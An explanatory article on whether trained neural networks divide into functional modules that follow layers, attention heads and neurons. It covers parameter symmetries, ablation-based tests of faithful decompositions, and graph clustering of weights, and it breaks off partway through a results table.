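# Modularity in neural networks: whether learned functions follow layers, heads and neurons

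## Layers, heads, neurons and modules

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. People design its layout by choosing the number of layers, their widths and the connections between them. Training then sets the weights through many small corrections, and nobody decides what any single weight is for. Modularity is the degree to which the trained network divides into parts with separate jobs. Those parts might match the components people designed, or each might span pieces of several components.

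The question comes up mostly in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that uses a network's weights and internal signals to work out how it computes its answers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps in that work: breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis. A poor choice of parts makes the other two steps harder.

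### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described the rest of the process in terms of a residual stream, and much later work has adopted their description. The stream at each token position starts as that token's vector. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. The stream itself does no computing. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token. The vector is a few hundred numbers long in small models and can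 be tens of thousands long in large ones.

Two kinds of layer alternate. An MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") works on each position separately. Leaving out some constants, it computes

$$a = \phi(W_{in}\,x), \qquad \text{output} = W_{out}\,a$$

where $x$ is the residual stream vector and $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number by itself. A common choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone; GELU is a smoother relative. A neuron is one entry of $a$. It comes with one row of $W_{in}$, which determines what makes the neuron active, and one column of $W_{out}$, which is the direction that the neuron adds to the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights.

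An attention layer moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads that run side by side, and each head computes

$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,W_O W_V\,x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,x_j\right)$$

The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ produce a "query" at position $i$ and a "key" at position $j$, and the match between the two gives a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive fractions that sum to one. These fractions form the attention pattern $A$, which determines how much position $i$ takes from each position $j$. The other two matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, produce the "value" and the "output". So a head has two parts: the QK circuit, $W_Q^\top W_K$, which determines where the head takes information from, and the OV circuit, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, which determines what information it takes. If one records the attention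 patterns and holds them fixed while running the network again, each attention layer becomes a linear function of its input.

Each head usually works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so $W_{OV}$ is a large matrix of low rank, meaning that only a few independent directions get through it. Textbooks describe the layer as joining the results of all heads end to end and multiplying them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that splitting this matrix into one block per head gives exactly the same result, so the layer's output is a sum over heads.

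All the weights of a network can be written as one long list, $\theta$. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) study a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, so its $\theta$ is a single point in a 67-million-dimensional space. They observe that this vector has no obvious division into parts. Layers, heads and neurons are one way to divide it. A part that combines some weights from layer one with some from layer three is equally valid mathematically, though it may not help explain the network.

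### Superposition and ablation

A "feature" is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image or a famous person's name in a text. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses tiny networks to show why a network may not give each feature its own neuron. The networks learned to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were present most of the time, the networks kept only the two most important, as directions at right angles to each other. When the features were rare, the networks stored more than two by letting their directions overlap. The overlap causes interference, because an active feature also registers weakly as others, but rare features seldom occur together and a ReLU can filter out the weak signals.

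In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This is one possible explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. The toy networks show only that superposition can happen, and the researchers said it was very unclear how far the result applies to real networks.

The usual way to test whether a part of a network matters is ablation, which means removing or replacing the part and observing what changes. The crude way to ablate a neuron or head is to multiply its output by zero; one can also substitute a value from another run. Whether a part matters depends on the input. A ReLU neuron contributes nothing on a sentence where its output is zero, and a weight matrix contributes nothing if it responds only to directions absent from the current vector. Bushnaq and colleagues build on this by looking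 for pieces of $\theta$ that one can remove, fully or partly, on a given input without harming the output. They note that a network that used everything equally on every input would have no separable parts to find.

### What "module" can mean

Sun and Guyon (2023), in *Modularity in Deep Learning*, found no agreed definition of a module. They cite Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman, who compare modularity to artistic beauty because people agree that it is important, but "nobody can say exactly what it means". Most uses of the term, however, have one of three meanings.

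Engineers often use "module" to mean a building block that a designer put in the network, such as a fully connected layer or the repeated block of an image network. Researchers who borrow from graph theory treat neurons as nodes and weights as links, and they define a module as a cluster with strong links inside and weak links to the rest. In the functional sense, a part that does one job is a module to the extent that it could do that job without the other parts.

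Béna and Goodman's experiment, as Sun and Guyon summarise it, shows that a network can be built in modules without its functions dividing the same way. The network was designed with two parallel halves and an adjustable number of links between them. Its task was to judge whether two digits had the same parity. Each half specialised in one digit only when the links between the halves were extremely few. With even a moderate number of links, the functions became entangled.

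From here on, we use "module" in the functional sense, to mean a part of a trained network that does one job and can be studied or removed largely on its own. We call layers, heads, neurons and weight matrices "architectural units", regardless of what they do.

### How function can depart from the architecture

One unit can have several functions. Polysemantic neurons are the familiar case, but attention heads can also have more than one. Elhage and colleagues give an example from very small models. Suppose a head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and its OV circuit then raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay". The head helps predict "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", but it also raises the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". This happens because where the head attends and what information it moves are computed separately, and neither computation can select only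 the correct combinations. A later paper on transformer circuits, *Beyond Components* (2025), uses a matrix factorisation to analyse single heads. It reports separate directions within one head for distinguishing meanings, marking important entities and handling the start of a sequence.

A function can also be spread across several units of the same layer, so that no single head or neuron performs it. *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) found heads whose queries and keys use largely the same subspaces, and Bushnaq and colleagues report attention components that typically span several heads. Superposition tends to produce both this spread and polysemanticity. If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, each feature is a direction over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many features.

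A function can also run through several layers. The standard example is induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by finding the previous occurrence of the current token and copying what came after it. In two-layer models, a head in the first layer adds to each position some information about the token before it. A head in the second layer then attends to a position whose preceding token matches the current one, and copies the token there. Neither head can do this alone. Such a chain can still fit the architecture. If the first head only records the previous token, and the second only matches and copies, then each head is a module and the two form a circuit. The architecture fails as a guide to modules when the computation within each layer is only a fragment of a step, or when one computation is spread over several layers with no clear division between them.

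Sharkey and colleagues concluded in early 2025 that networks do not naturally decompose into architectural components, and cited evidence against neurons, heads and layers in turn. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) reaches much the same conclusion. These conclusions are not independent, because the groups overlap with each other and with the one behind *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, and they develop methods meant to replace the architectural units. The case for treating neurons as natural units has become considerably stronger since then.

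### Why the architectural units are not arbitrary

Although $\theta$ is a long list, some ways of dividing it are better than others. We can see why by looking at which changes to the weights leave the network's function exactly the same. Mathematicians call these changes symmetries, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys them.

Start with two weight matrices in a row and nothing in between. For any invertible matrix $g$,

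$$W_2 W_1 = (W_2\,g^{-1})(g\,W_1)$$

so one can mix the hidden numbers between the two matrices in any invertible way, undo the mixing at the next step, and get the same outputs. There is no fact about which hidden number is "the" unit. The residual stream is nearly as loose: rotate it, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and (given a suitable form of normalisation) nothing changes.

An MLP layer puts a nonlinear function between the two matrices. The function acts on each number separately, so mixing the numbers beforehand no longer cancels afterwards. With GELU, the only change that preserves the layer's output is reordering the neurons (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, 2025). ReLU also allows rescaling, such as doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights. The gated MLP layers of Llama-style models, known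 as SwiGLU blocks, allow a similar rescaling in one of their two input branches (*Same Function, Different Gradients*, 2026). None of these layers allows two typical neurons to be blended into a new pair.

When the nonlinearity is tanh, an S-shaped curve, two networks of this kind that compute the same function must, under known conditions, have the same neurons, except possibly for their order and signs. Zhao and colleagues describe cases where ReLU networks have extra, hidden symmetries. Even so, the nonlinearity makes the neuron directions special, and they are usually called a "privileged basis". In their work on superposition, Elhage and colleagues caution that a privileged basis makes it sensible to ask whether a neuron has a meaning, but doesn't guarantee that it has one.

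A head owes its standing to the softmax. Inside the head, values and outputs have nothing nonlinear between them, so the trick with $g$ works again:

$$W_O W_V = (W_O\,g^{-1})(g\,W_V)$$

For a head of width 64, the matrix $g$ has 64 × 64 = 4,096 free entries, and the head computes the same function for every invertible choice of them, so there is no particular reason to treat a single coordinate of its value vector as a unit. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) compares a head to a neuron whose output is a sequence of vectors, except that a neuron allows at most a rescaling, while a head allows any invertible change of its output space. Queries and keys have the same freedom in the original transformer design. Many current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. This limits the query-key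 freedom to rotation and scaling within pairs of coordinates, but leaves the freedom between values and outputs unchanged.

This freedom does not extend across heads. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) reports a small numerical check on a layer with two heads of width four. Of the 40,320 possible orderings of the eight coordinates, only the 1,152 that kept each head's four coordinates together left the output unchanged.

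Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, prove the general result and a version for rotary encoding. Suppose two attention layers compute the same function, their matrices have full rank, and no two heads within a layer have the same query-key matrix. Then the layers have the same number of heads, and reordering the heads and changing coordinates inside them turns one layer into the other. A head is therefore a real feature of what the layer computes, and an analyst can't choose its boundaries arbitrarily. This result is about the formula, however, and a well-defined head can still do several things.

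### Two heads with one pattern

The theorem has a condition in it, that no two heads share a query-key matrix, and a good deal hangs on that condition. Suppose two heads in a layer do have the same attention pattern $A$. Their combined contribution at position $i$ is

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,W^{1}_{OV}\,x_j + \sum_j A_{ij}\,W^{2}_{OV}\,x_j = \sum_j A_{ij}\left(W^{1}_{OV} + W^{2}_{OV}\right)x_j$$

The two OV matrices simply add. Everything downstream receives the sum, and how much of it came from which head makes no difference. The boundary between the heads does no work. Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, use this fact to merge heads with identical score matrices into one. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) does the same, and proves for a simplified layer that once the merging is done the function fixes the remaining list of heads. (Neurons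 obey a similar rule. If two neurons in a layer have the same input weights, their output directions add.)

A network might well have a reason to give two heads the same attention pattern. One head of width 64 can carry at most 64 independent directions from one position to another, while two heads with the same pattern can carry 128. Elhage and colleagues remark that models sometimes dedicate an additional head to a pattern for this purpose. Such a pair is in effect one head of width 128. Treated separately, the two heads allow 2 × 4,096 = 8,192 free numbers in the choice of value coordinates; treated as one, they allow 128 × 128 = 16,384, because one can also mix coordinates between the heads.

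Randomly drawn weights would never give two heads exactly the same attention pattern, but trained weights aren't random draws. Near matches also matter almost as much as exact ones, because redrawing the border between two heads with similar patterns changes the output only slightly. Two heads may also have matching patterns on one kind of text and different patterns on another, in which case the position of the border affects the output only on the second kind. Comparing the product $W_Q^\top W_K$ is a better way to find such pairs than comparing the query and key matrices separately, since heads with identical scores can have quite different queries and keys.

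This matters for circuit analysis, the search for a set of connected parts that together produce one behaviour. According to *Beyond Components*, earlier work on circuits typically treats heads or layers as atomic, including well-known studies of how models recall facts and identify the indirect object of a sentence. Such a search can return individual heads, but not part of a head or two heads as a single part.

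Measurements of a head's importance depend on how the network is divided into heads. Theus and colleagues describe how to split one head into two with the same QK circuit, giving a share $\alpha$ of the OV matrix to one and $1-\alpha$ to the other. The network behaves identically for every $\alpha$. But ablating the first head removes half the original head's contribution when $\alpha = 0.5$, nearly all of it when $\alpha = 0.9$, and none when $\alpha = 0$, in which case the first head looks useless and the second indispensable. Scores based on gradients, which estimate how sensitive the output is to each weight, have a related weakness even for a single head. *Same Function, Different Gradients* shows that scaling a head's queries up and its keys down by the same factor leaves its attention scores unchanged but can change how it ranks against other heads.

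## What would count as evidence of a module

An importance score for one part can't show where that part ends and the next begins, because the score changes when the boundary moves, as it did for the head split in two. A division of the network therefore has to be judged as a whole, including both the full list of parts and the rule for which ones the network needs on a given input. Six tests help decide whether a division describes something the network learned.

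| Test | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Each input needs only a few of the parts | Arbitrary slicings in which every input needs every slice |
| One can remove the unneeded parts in any combination | Parts that look idle only because they cancel; private parts for single inputs |
| The description is shorter than one in neurons and heads, at equal accuracy | Relabelling that adds complexity; the whole network counted as one part |
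| The result is better than on shuffled or untrained weights | Structure that comes from the data or the method |
| The same parts recur across random seeds | Accidents of one run |
| The parts correctly predict the effect of an edit | Accounts that fit past behaviour but not the mechanism |

### Near-decomposability

The idea behind the first two tests appears in Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Simon imagined a building whose outer walls insulate perfectly, whose walls between rooms insulate well, and whose cubicle partitions insulate badly. If temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles within each room reach almost the same temperature after a few hours, though the rooms may still differ. After a few days, the temperature is nearly uniform throughout the building.

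Let the table entry $r_{ij}$ be the rate at which heat flows between cubicles $i$ and $j$. With the cubicles listed room by room, the large rates form square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is at most some small number $\varepsilon$. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. Each block behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. Its long-run behavior depends on the others only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to track how the rooms affect each other over that time.

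Measured rates of heat flow determine the blocks, so a wall that let heat through freely would not count as a boundary, even if it appeared on the floor plan. Similarly, layers and heads are divisions in a network's design, and they mark module boundaries only if the measured interactions across them are weak. The definition also includes a tolerance, $\varepsilon$, and Simon noted that fewer systems qualify as $\varepsilon$ gets smaller.

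Simon's rates are fixed, but the parts of a neural network that matter change with the input, so the newer tests check for independence on each input separately.

### Removal in any combination

Suppose a decomposition writes the weights as a sum of components, $\theta = \sum_c \theta_c$, and marks a set $S(x)$ of them as needed on input $x$. Sparse use means that $S(x)$ is small for a typical input. Mechanistic faithfulness, as Bushnaq and colleagues define it, means that

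$$f\Big(x \,\Big|\, \sum_{c \in S(x)} \theta_c + \sum_{c \notin S(x)} m_c\,\theta_c\Big) \approx f(x \mid \theta) \quad \text{for every choice of } m_c \in [0,1]$$

where $f(x \mid \theta)$ is the network's output on $x$ with weights $\theta$. Setting $m_c = 0$ removes a component, $m_c = 1$ keeps it, and values in between remove part of it. In practice Bushnaq and colleagues replace the yes-or-no set with a score from 0 to 1, the causal importance, and let $m_c$ range from that score up to 1.

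A weaker and more common test removes all the unneeded components together, which checks only the case where every $m_c$ is zero. Two components are enough to show the difference. Let component A add 3 to an output and component B subtract 3:

$$y = y_0 + 3\,m_A - 3\,m_B$$

Component A adds 3 to the output and component B subtracts 3, so removing both leaves the output at $y_0$, the same as in the intact network. Both therefore look idle under the weaker test. Removing only B changes the output to $y_0 + 3$, and removing only A changes it to $y_0 - 3$, so under the stricter test both count as needed on this input. If A and B cancel on every input, they can instead be merged into one component that contributes nothing. The merged component has a single $m$, so A and B can no longer be removed separately.

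Components of language models sometimes counteract each other. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) examined how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Three heads copy the right name towards the output, and two others make whichever name they attend to less likely. The two groups only partly cancel out, but someone who removed both together would underestimate the effect of each.

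The pair also shows that searching for the smallest sufficient set of components can conflict with mechanistic faithfulness. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) grades circuits by how far one can trim them. One of the stricter grades, subset-minimality, requires that removing any group of parts breaks the circuit. A circuit containing A and B fails this test because removing both together doesn't break the circuit, yet mechanistic faithfulness requires including them.

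For the prompt "The princess lost", Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents (rank-one pieces of single weight matrices) that gave the next word "her" a probability of 0.895 when all the others were removed. The full network gives it only 0.586, which is already a reason for doubt, since a faithful part of a network shouldn't give a much higher probability than the whole. When a search procedure chose which of the other subcomponents to remove, and by how much, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six support "her" but do not suppress the computations that favour other words. In a post about the work, Bushnaq and colleagues say that this casts doubt on most circuits found by other methods. They are promoting a rival method, but the objection applies to any circuit that researchers checked only by removing everything else at once.

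Redundancy is a different problem, and removing components in any combination doesn't solve it. If either of two components can do a job alone, a list that names only one of them passes the test, because the other can be removed without changing the output. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this arrangement an OR gate and prove that the smallest set that reproduces the output includes just one branch of each such gate. To find both branches, they combine ordinary removal with the reverse experiment, in which they run the network on an altered text and restore parts of the original run to see which ones bring back the answer.

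*Interpretability in the Wild* reports that removing all the name-copying heads shrank the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names by only 5%, because backup heads took over. The researchers then added a completeness test, which removes the same group of heads from the proposed circuit and from the full model and checks whether the two still behave alike. Randomly chosen groups gave small discrepancies, but a greedy search, which built up a group one head at a time to maximize the discrepancy, found mismatches of up to 87% of the original score gap. A claim about every group of heads therefore needs a deliberate search for the worst one, because random sampling can make an incomplete circuit look complete.

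### A private component for every input

Bushnaq and colleagues describe a decomposition that is perfect by most measures but worthless. For each training input $x$, it has a component $\theta_x$ that produces the network's output on $x$ when used alone and is marked as needed only on $x$. A filler component, marked as never needed, equals the network's weights $\theta$ minus the sum of all the other components. The components therefore sum exactly to $\theta$, each training input uses just one of them, and the reconstruction has no error. But the decomposition is a lookup table that anyone could build without looking inside the network, and it is no help on a new input.

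Take a network with a single weight, $\theta = 2$, so that the output is $2x$, and let the training inputs be 1, 5 and 10. Each private component can simply be 2. The filler is then $2 - 6 = -4$. On the input 5, where the right answer is 10:

| Components left in | Total weight | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 2 | 10 |
| All four | 2 | 10 |
| Its own and one other private component | 4 | 20 |
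| Its own and the filler | −2 | −10 |

The decomposition gives the right answer when one removes all of the unneeded components or none of them, but it fails when one removes only some. As with the cancelling pair, the unneeded components cancel only when all are present, because the two other private components add 4 to the weight and the filler subtracts 4. The decomposition that passes has a single component, equal to 2, which is needed on all three inputs.

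Training a model to imitate a function with few active units can give it the wrong mechanism, even when its outputs are accurate. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this with a transcoder, a wide and sparse substitute for a layer, trained to output the absolute value of each number in a list. The natural solution uses two units per number, one for positive values and one for negative. When about 5% of the training data was one repeated list, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere, the transcoder devoted a unit to that list, so that one unit could be active instead of three. The original function treats that list like any other, so the transcoder had memorised something that the original had not. Olah presents the note as preliminary, and it concerns a substitute layer rather than a division of weights.

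### Combining explanations of single inputs

Researchers usually explain a network one input at a time, and they would like to add those explanations up. Suppose the components in $S_1$ account for the output on $x_1$, and those in $S_2$ for the output on $x_2$. If the decomposition is mechanistically faithful, then

$$f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{c \in S_1 \cup S_2} \theta_c\Big) \approx f(x_1 \mid \theta), \qquad f\Big(x_2 \,\Big|\, \sum_{c \in S_1 \cup S_2} \theta_c\Big) \approx f(x_2 \mid \theta)$$

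The combined set contains everything in $S_1$, and keeping the rest does no harm on $x_1$ because it isn't needed there. The same holds for $x_2$ and $S_2$. We can repeat this with a third input, then with all the inputs that involve pronouns, for example, and in principle with the network's whole range of behaviour.

The lookup table fails at the first step, because combining the private components for inputs 1 and 5 gives a weight of 4, which is wrong for both. Removing all the unneeded parts at once can't reveal this failure, because that test never runs the network with the components of two explanations present together.

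### How much robustness to demand

The "any combination" requirement is too strict if taken literally. When a network stores many computations in superposition, the ones it isn't using still slightly affect the output. Suppose 10,000 unused components each add or subtract 0.001, with random signs. Together they typically shift the output by about 0.1, because most of their contributions cancel. But a search procedure that can choose what to remove will take out every component with a negative contribution, and the remaining ones shift the output by about 5. The strict standard would then count all the components as needed, although a sensible explanation of the computation would leave them out.

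Simon's definition doesn't help here, because $\varepsilon$ limits each small interaction separately, not the combined effect of thousands chosen to point the same way. Olah reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. If the network spreads a feature over ten neurons that also represent other features, the layer's response to small changes in its input should have one large component that matters and nine small ones that result from the sharing. A good substitute for the layer should omit the nine small ones.

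Bushnaq and colleagues make the search procedure use the same removals across a whole batch of inputs, because a pattern tuned to the leakage on one sentence has little effect on the next, whereas a real defect, such as a misplaced private component, causes errors on many. They base the choice of tolerance on practical use. Someone who wants to delete a model's knowledge of biology will remove the components used for biology and needs the model to behave the same on other subjects. That person doesn't need protection against a removal pattern fitted to the noise in one unrelated sentence.

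This is reasonable for editing but leaves the scientific question partly open, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer. Nobody knows how much robustness is enough for explanations of single inputs to add up to an explanation of the whole. Their decomposition survives a short search for damaging removals but fails under a longer one, and it is unclear how much of that failure is harmless leakage. A useful report of robustness would give the strength of the search, the number of inputs that had to share a removal pattern, and the resulting error. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) instead looks only for the mechanisms that process a chosen set of inputs, so a claim based on this approach should also state the range of inputs.

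### Description length

Treating the entire network as one component trivially satisfies the sparse-use criterion, because every input then needs exactly one component. Some measure of size has to rule this out. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* bases its measure on the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best account of some data is the shortest. It grants that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate but calls it "unnecessarily long". The method assumed that this account is longer than necessary, and researchers can check that by measurement.

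The comparison has to count the size of the parts as well as their number. In the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues study, the residual stream has 768 dimensions and each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons. Each neuron has 1,536 weights, 768 for input and 768 for output. A rank-one piece of an MLP matrix takes 3,840 numbers, because it needs one vector of length 768 and one of length 3,072. So 100 such pieces take as many numbers as 250 neurons. The comparison also has to count the full list of available parts, because a lookup table uses only one component per input but its list contains a full set of weights for every training example.

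Even a careful count measures only a proxy. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a short description of the weights in use is different from a short description of the computation they perform, and that nobody has a general measure of how simple a component is. Olah considers an overly long account a less serious failure than an unfaithful one, because it is harder to understand but still true.

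Using sparse use as the criterion can also miss real parts. In the discussion of their post, Bushnaq and colleagues accept that their method would struggle to separate many circuits in one layer if the network used all of them on every token. Simon noted a similar exception in the economy, which divides fairly well into industries, although household consumption has strong links to most of them.

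### Random weights and random seeds

A method may find orderly parts even in a network that has not been trained. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal signals as sums of a few directions from a large learned list. The researchers applied sparse autoencoders to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and to copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread. A language model wrote a description of each direction, and the researchers scored how well the description predicted where that direction was active. The scores for trained and random models were often similar, especially in the larger models. When the researchers fed a trained model random noise in place of consistent word vectors,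 the scores fell nearly to chance.

Text has its own sparse structure, which random weights may preserve. Trained and random models did differ on one measure, the range of tokens each direction responded to. This range widened in later layers of trained models but stayed at one or a few tokens in random models. Readable parts are therefore weak evidence of learned modules unless the same method does clearly worse on random weights. Shuffling the weights within a trained matrix is an even closer control, because it changes only their arrangement.

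Random seeds, the starting numbers for a training run, allow two checks. The first is to rerun the decomposition on the same network with a new seed, which tests the method. If the parts change, at least some of them reflect the method's starting point, although redundancy in the network can have the same effect, because the search may pick either of two interchangeable parts. The second is to train a new network from a different seed and decompose it, which tests whether training regularly produces the same parts. Finding different parts in the new network is weaker evidence against the original ones, because two networks may solve the same problem in different ways. Both comparisons must ignore differences that don't affect the function, such as the order of the neurons.

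### Predicting an edit

If a part does one job, someone who changes it should be able to predict what will change and what will stay the same. *Interpretability in the Wild* used its circuit to predict a failure. The model finds the right name partly by detecting which name has already appeared twice, so adding a sentence that repeats the right name should make the model favor the wrong one more often. With that sentence added, the model favored the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With a control sentence that instead repeated the name that had already appeared twice, the rate was 0.4%. The researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

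Editing the weights is a more direct test. In *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project, performance improved at once when the writer switched to training only the one subcomponent whose label mentioned only German. The write-up reasonably treats this as "some evidence" of real structure. But success on the target behaviour is not enough, because ordinary fine-tuning can also change one behaviour without identifying any module. When Bushnaq and colleagues edited a subcomponent for emoticons by hand, fine-tuning on 947 examples gave a better balance between the intended change and side effects than the hand edit did. The informative part of a prediction is what won't change, provided that the analyst writes it down before making the edit.

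### Results that would favour neurons and heads

All six tests also apply to architectural units, since one can write $\theta$ as a sum over neurons and heads and test which of them are necessary for each input. The clearest evidence for these units would be that neurons match a learned decomposition on accuracy and robustness while using no more active weights. Further evidence would be that a method free to choose any direction repeatedly returns single neurons, and does so much more often than on random weights. A third piece of evidence would be that describing an MLP layer in a randomly rotated set of directions takes many more parts than describing it in neurons, for the same accuracy.

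If heads are modules, the pieces inside one head should become necessary on the same inputs, while pieces from different heads should not. A component that spans two heads with the same attention pattern is only weak evidence against heads as modules in general, because the boundary between those two heads has no functional effect. A component that spans heads with clearly different patterns is much stronger evidence. If layers are modules, each step of a longer computation should finish within one layer, so that one can replace that step without changing the others.

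The answers may differ from one kind of unit to another. Neurons could be good units in a model's MLP layers even if its attention functions span several heads, so showing that a method finds better units than heads doesn't show that it finds better units than neurons.

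## Clusters in the graph of weights

An early and direct way to look for modules keeps neurons as the basic units and groups them into modules in the graph-theory sense, as clusters of tightly linked neurons. Two neurons in adjacent layers are joined by an edge whose strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. This resembles Simon's table of heat flows, with weights in place of flow rates. A cluster can span the whole depth of the network. The method needs no data because the graph depends only on the weights.

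*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to image classifiers. It replaced an earlier version, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020). Both are now mainly of historical interest, but they introduced a comparison with shuffled weights that later methods still need.

### The normalised cut

Let $A_{ij}$ be the strength of the edge between neurons $i$ and $j$, or zero if there is none. A neuron's degree is the total strength of its edges, $d_i = \sum_j A_{ij}$. The volume of a set of neurons, $\operatorname{vol}(X)$, is the sum of their degrees, and $W(X, \bar X)$ is the total strength of the edges that lead from $X$ to the rest of the network. If the groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$ together contain every neuron exactly once, their normalised cut, or n-cut, is

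$$\text{n-cut}(X_1, \dots, X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar X_i)}{\operatorname{vol}(X_i)}$$

Each term is the fraction of a group's edge strength that leads out of the group. It is 0 for a group with no outside connections and 1 for a group with no internal ones. Without the division by volume, the smallest cut would often separate a single weakly connected neuron from the rest of the network. Dividing by volume makes that neuron's term 1, the maximum, because a neuron has no edge to itself.

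Filan and colleagues also interpret the n-cut in terms of probability. If you pick one of the $k$ groups at random, then pick one of the edge ends attached to its neurons with probability proportional to the edge's strength, the chance that this edge leaves the group is the n-cut divided by $k$.

### A network of six neurons

An example network has three layers of two neurons each: $a_1$ and $b_1$, $a_2$ and $b_2$, and $a_3$ and $b_3$. Between neighbouring layers, neurons with the same letter have a link of strength 5, and neurons with different letters have a link of strength 1. The neurons in the outer layers therefore have degree 6, and those in the middle layer have degree 12.

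| Split | Strength of the cut edges | Volumes | n-cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| The $a$ chain and the $b$ chain | 4 | 24 and 24 | 4/24 + 4/24 = 1/3 |
| The first layer and the rest | 12 | 12 and 36 | 12/12 + 12/36 = 4/3 |
| The middle layer and the outer two | 24 | 24 and 24 | 24/24 + 24/24 = 2 |

The chains score much better than the layers, as they should. But a layer would have scored badly whatever the weights were, because neurons in the same layer share no edge, and a group that lies within one layer therefore always contributes the maximum of 1. Finding clusters that cross layers is thus no evidence that layers are poor modules.

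A low n-cut isn't informative by itself either. Weights are always uneven, and a search through many splits will find one where this unevenness lowers the n-cut. The result should therefore be compared with the n-cut for shuffled weights, the control described earlier. Filan and colleagues randomly rearranged the entries within each weight matrix, built a new graph and clustered it in the same way. The shuffled copy has the same bias against layers as the original, so any consistent difference in n-cut must come from how training arranged the weights.

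### Spectral clustering

The main MLPs in these experiments have up to about 1,800 nodes, and some of the image networks have more, so nobody could try every split. Spectral clustering finds a good split, though not always the best one, in four steps:

1. Compute the graph Laplacian, $L = D - A$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the degrees, and divide each row by that neuron's degree to get $L_{norm} = D^{-1}L$.
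2. Find the $k$ eigenvectors of $L_{norm}$ with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector $u$ assigns one number to every neuron.
3. Treat the $k$ numbers for each neuron as the coordinates of a point.
4. Group nearby points with k-means, a procedure that assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats.

The reason this works is an identity for the Laplacian:

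$$u^\top L\,u = \sum_{i<j} A_{ij}\,(u_i - u_j)^2$$

The sum is small when strongly linked neurons have similar numbers. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues keep the sum small relative to their own overall size, so they give neurons in a tight cluster similar numbers. Minimising the n-cut exactly would require every neuron in a group to have the same number. Using eigenvectors relaxes that requirement, which makes the problem easy to solve, but k-means is then needed to turn the numbers back into groups.

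For the six neurons, the eigenvalues are 0, 1/3, 1, 1, 5/3 and 2. The eigenvector for 0 has the same value for every neuron, so it doesn't separate them. The eigenvector for 1/3 is +1 for each neuron in the $a$ chain and −1 for each in the $b$ chain, so k-means recovers the two chains. The second-smallest eigenvalue, 1/3, is also a lower bound on the n-cut of any split into two groups. Splitting the neurons into the two chains gives an n-cut of exactly 1/3, so no other split into two has a lower n-cut.

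### Trained networks against their shuffles

The 2020 experiments used MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained on three collections of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and photographs of objects and animals (CIFAR-10). After ordinary training, the researchers pruned the networks, removing 90% of the weights as training continued. For each collection, they trained ten networks without dropout and ten with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. They then split each network into four groups and compared its n-cut with those of 320 shuffled copies.

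| Images | Dropout | Mean n-cut, trained | Mean n-cut, shuffled | Networks below all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 1.880 | 1.992 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 1.726 | 2.013 | 10 of 10 |
| MNIST | No | 2.000 | 2.042 | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST | Yes | 1.840 | 2.039 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 2.06 | 2.001 | 1 of 10 |
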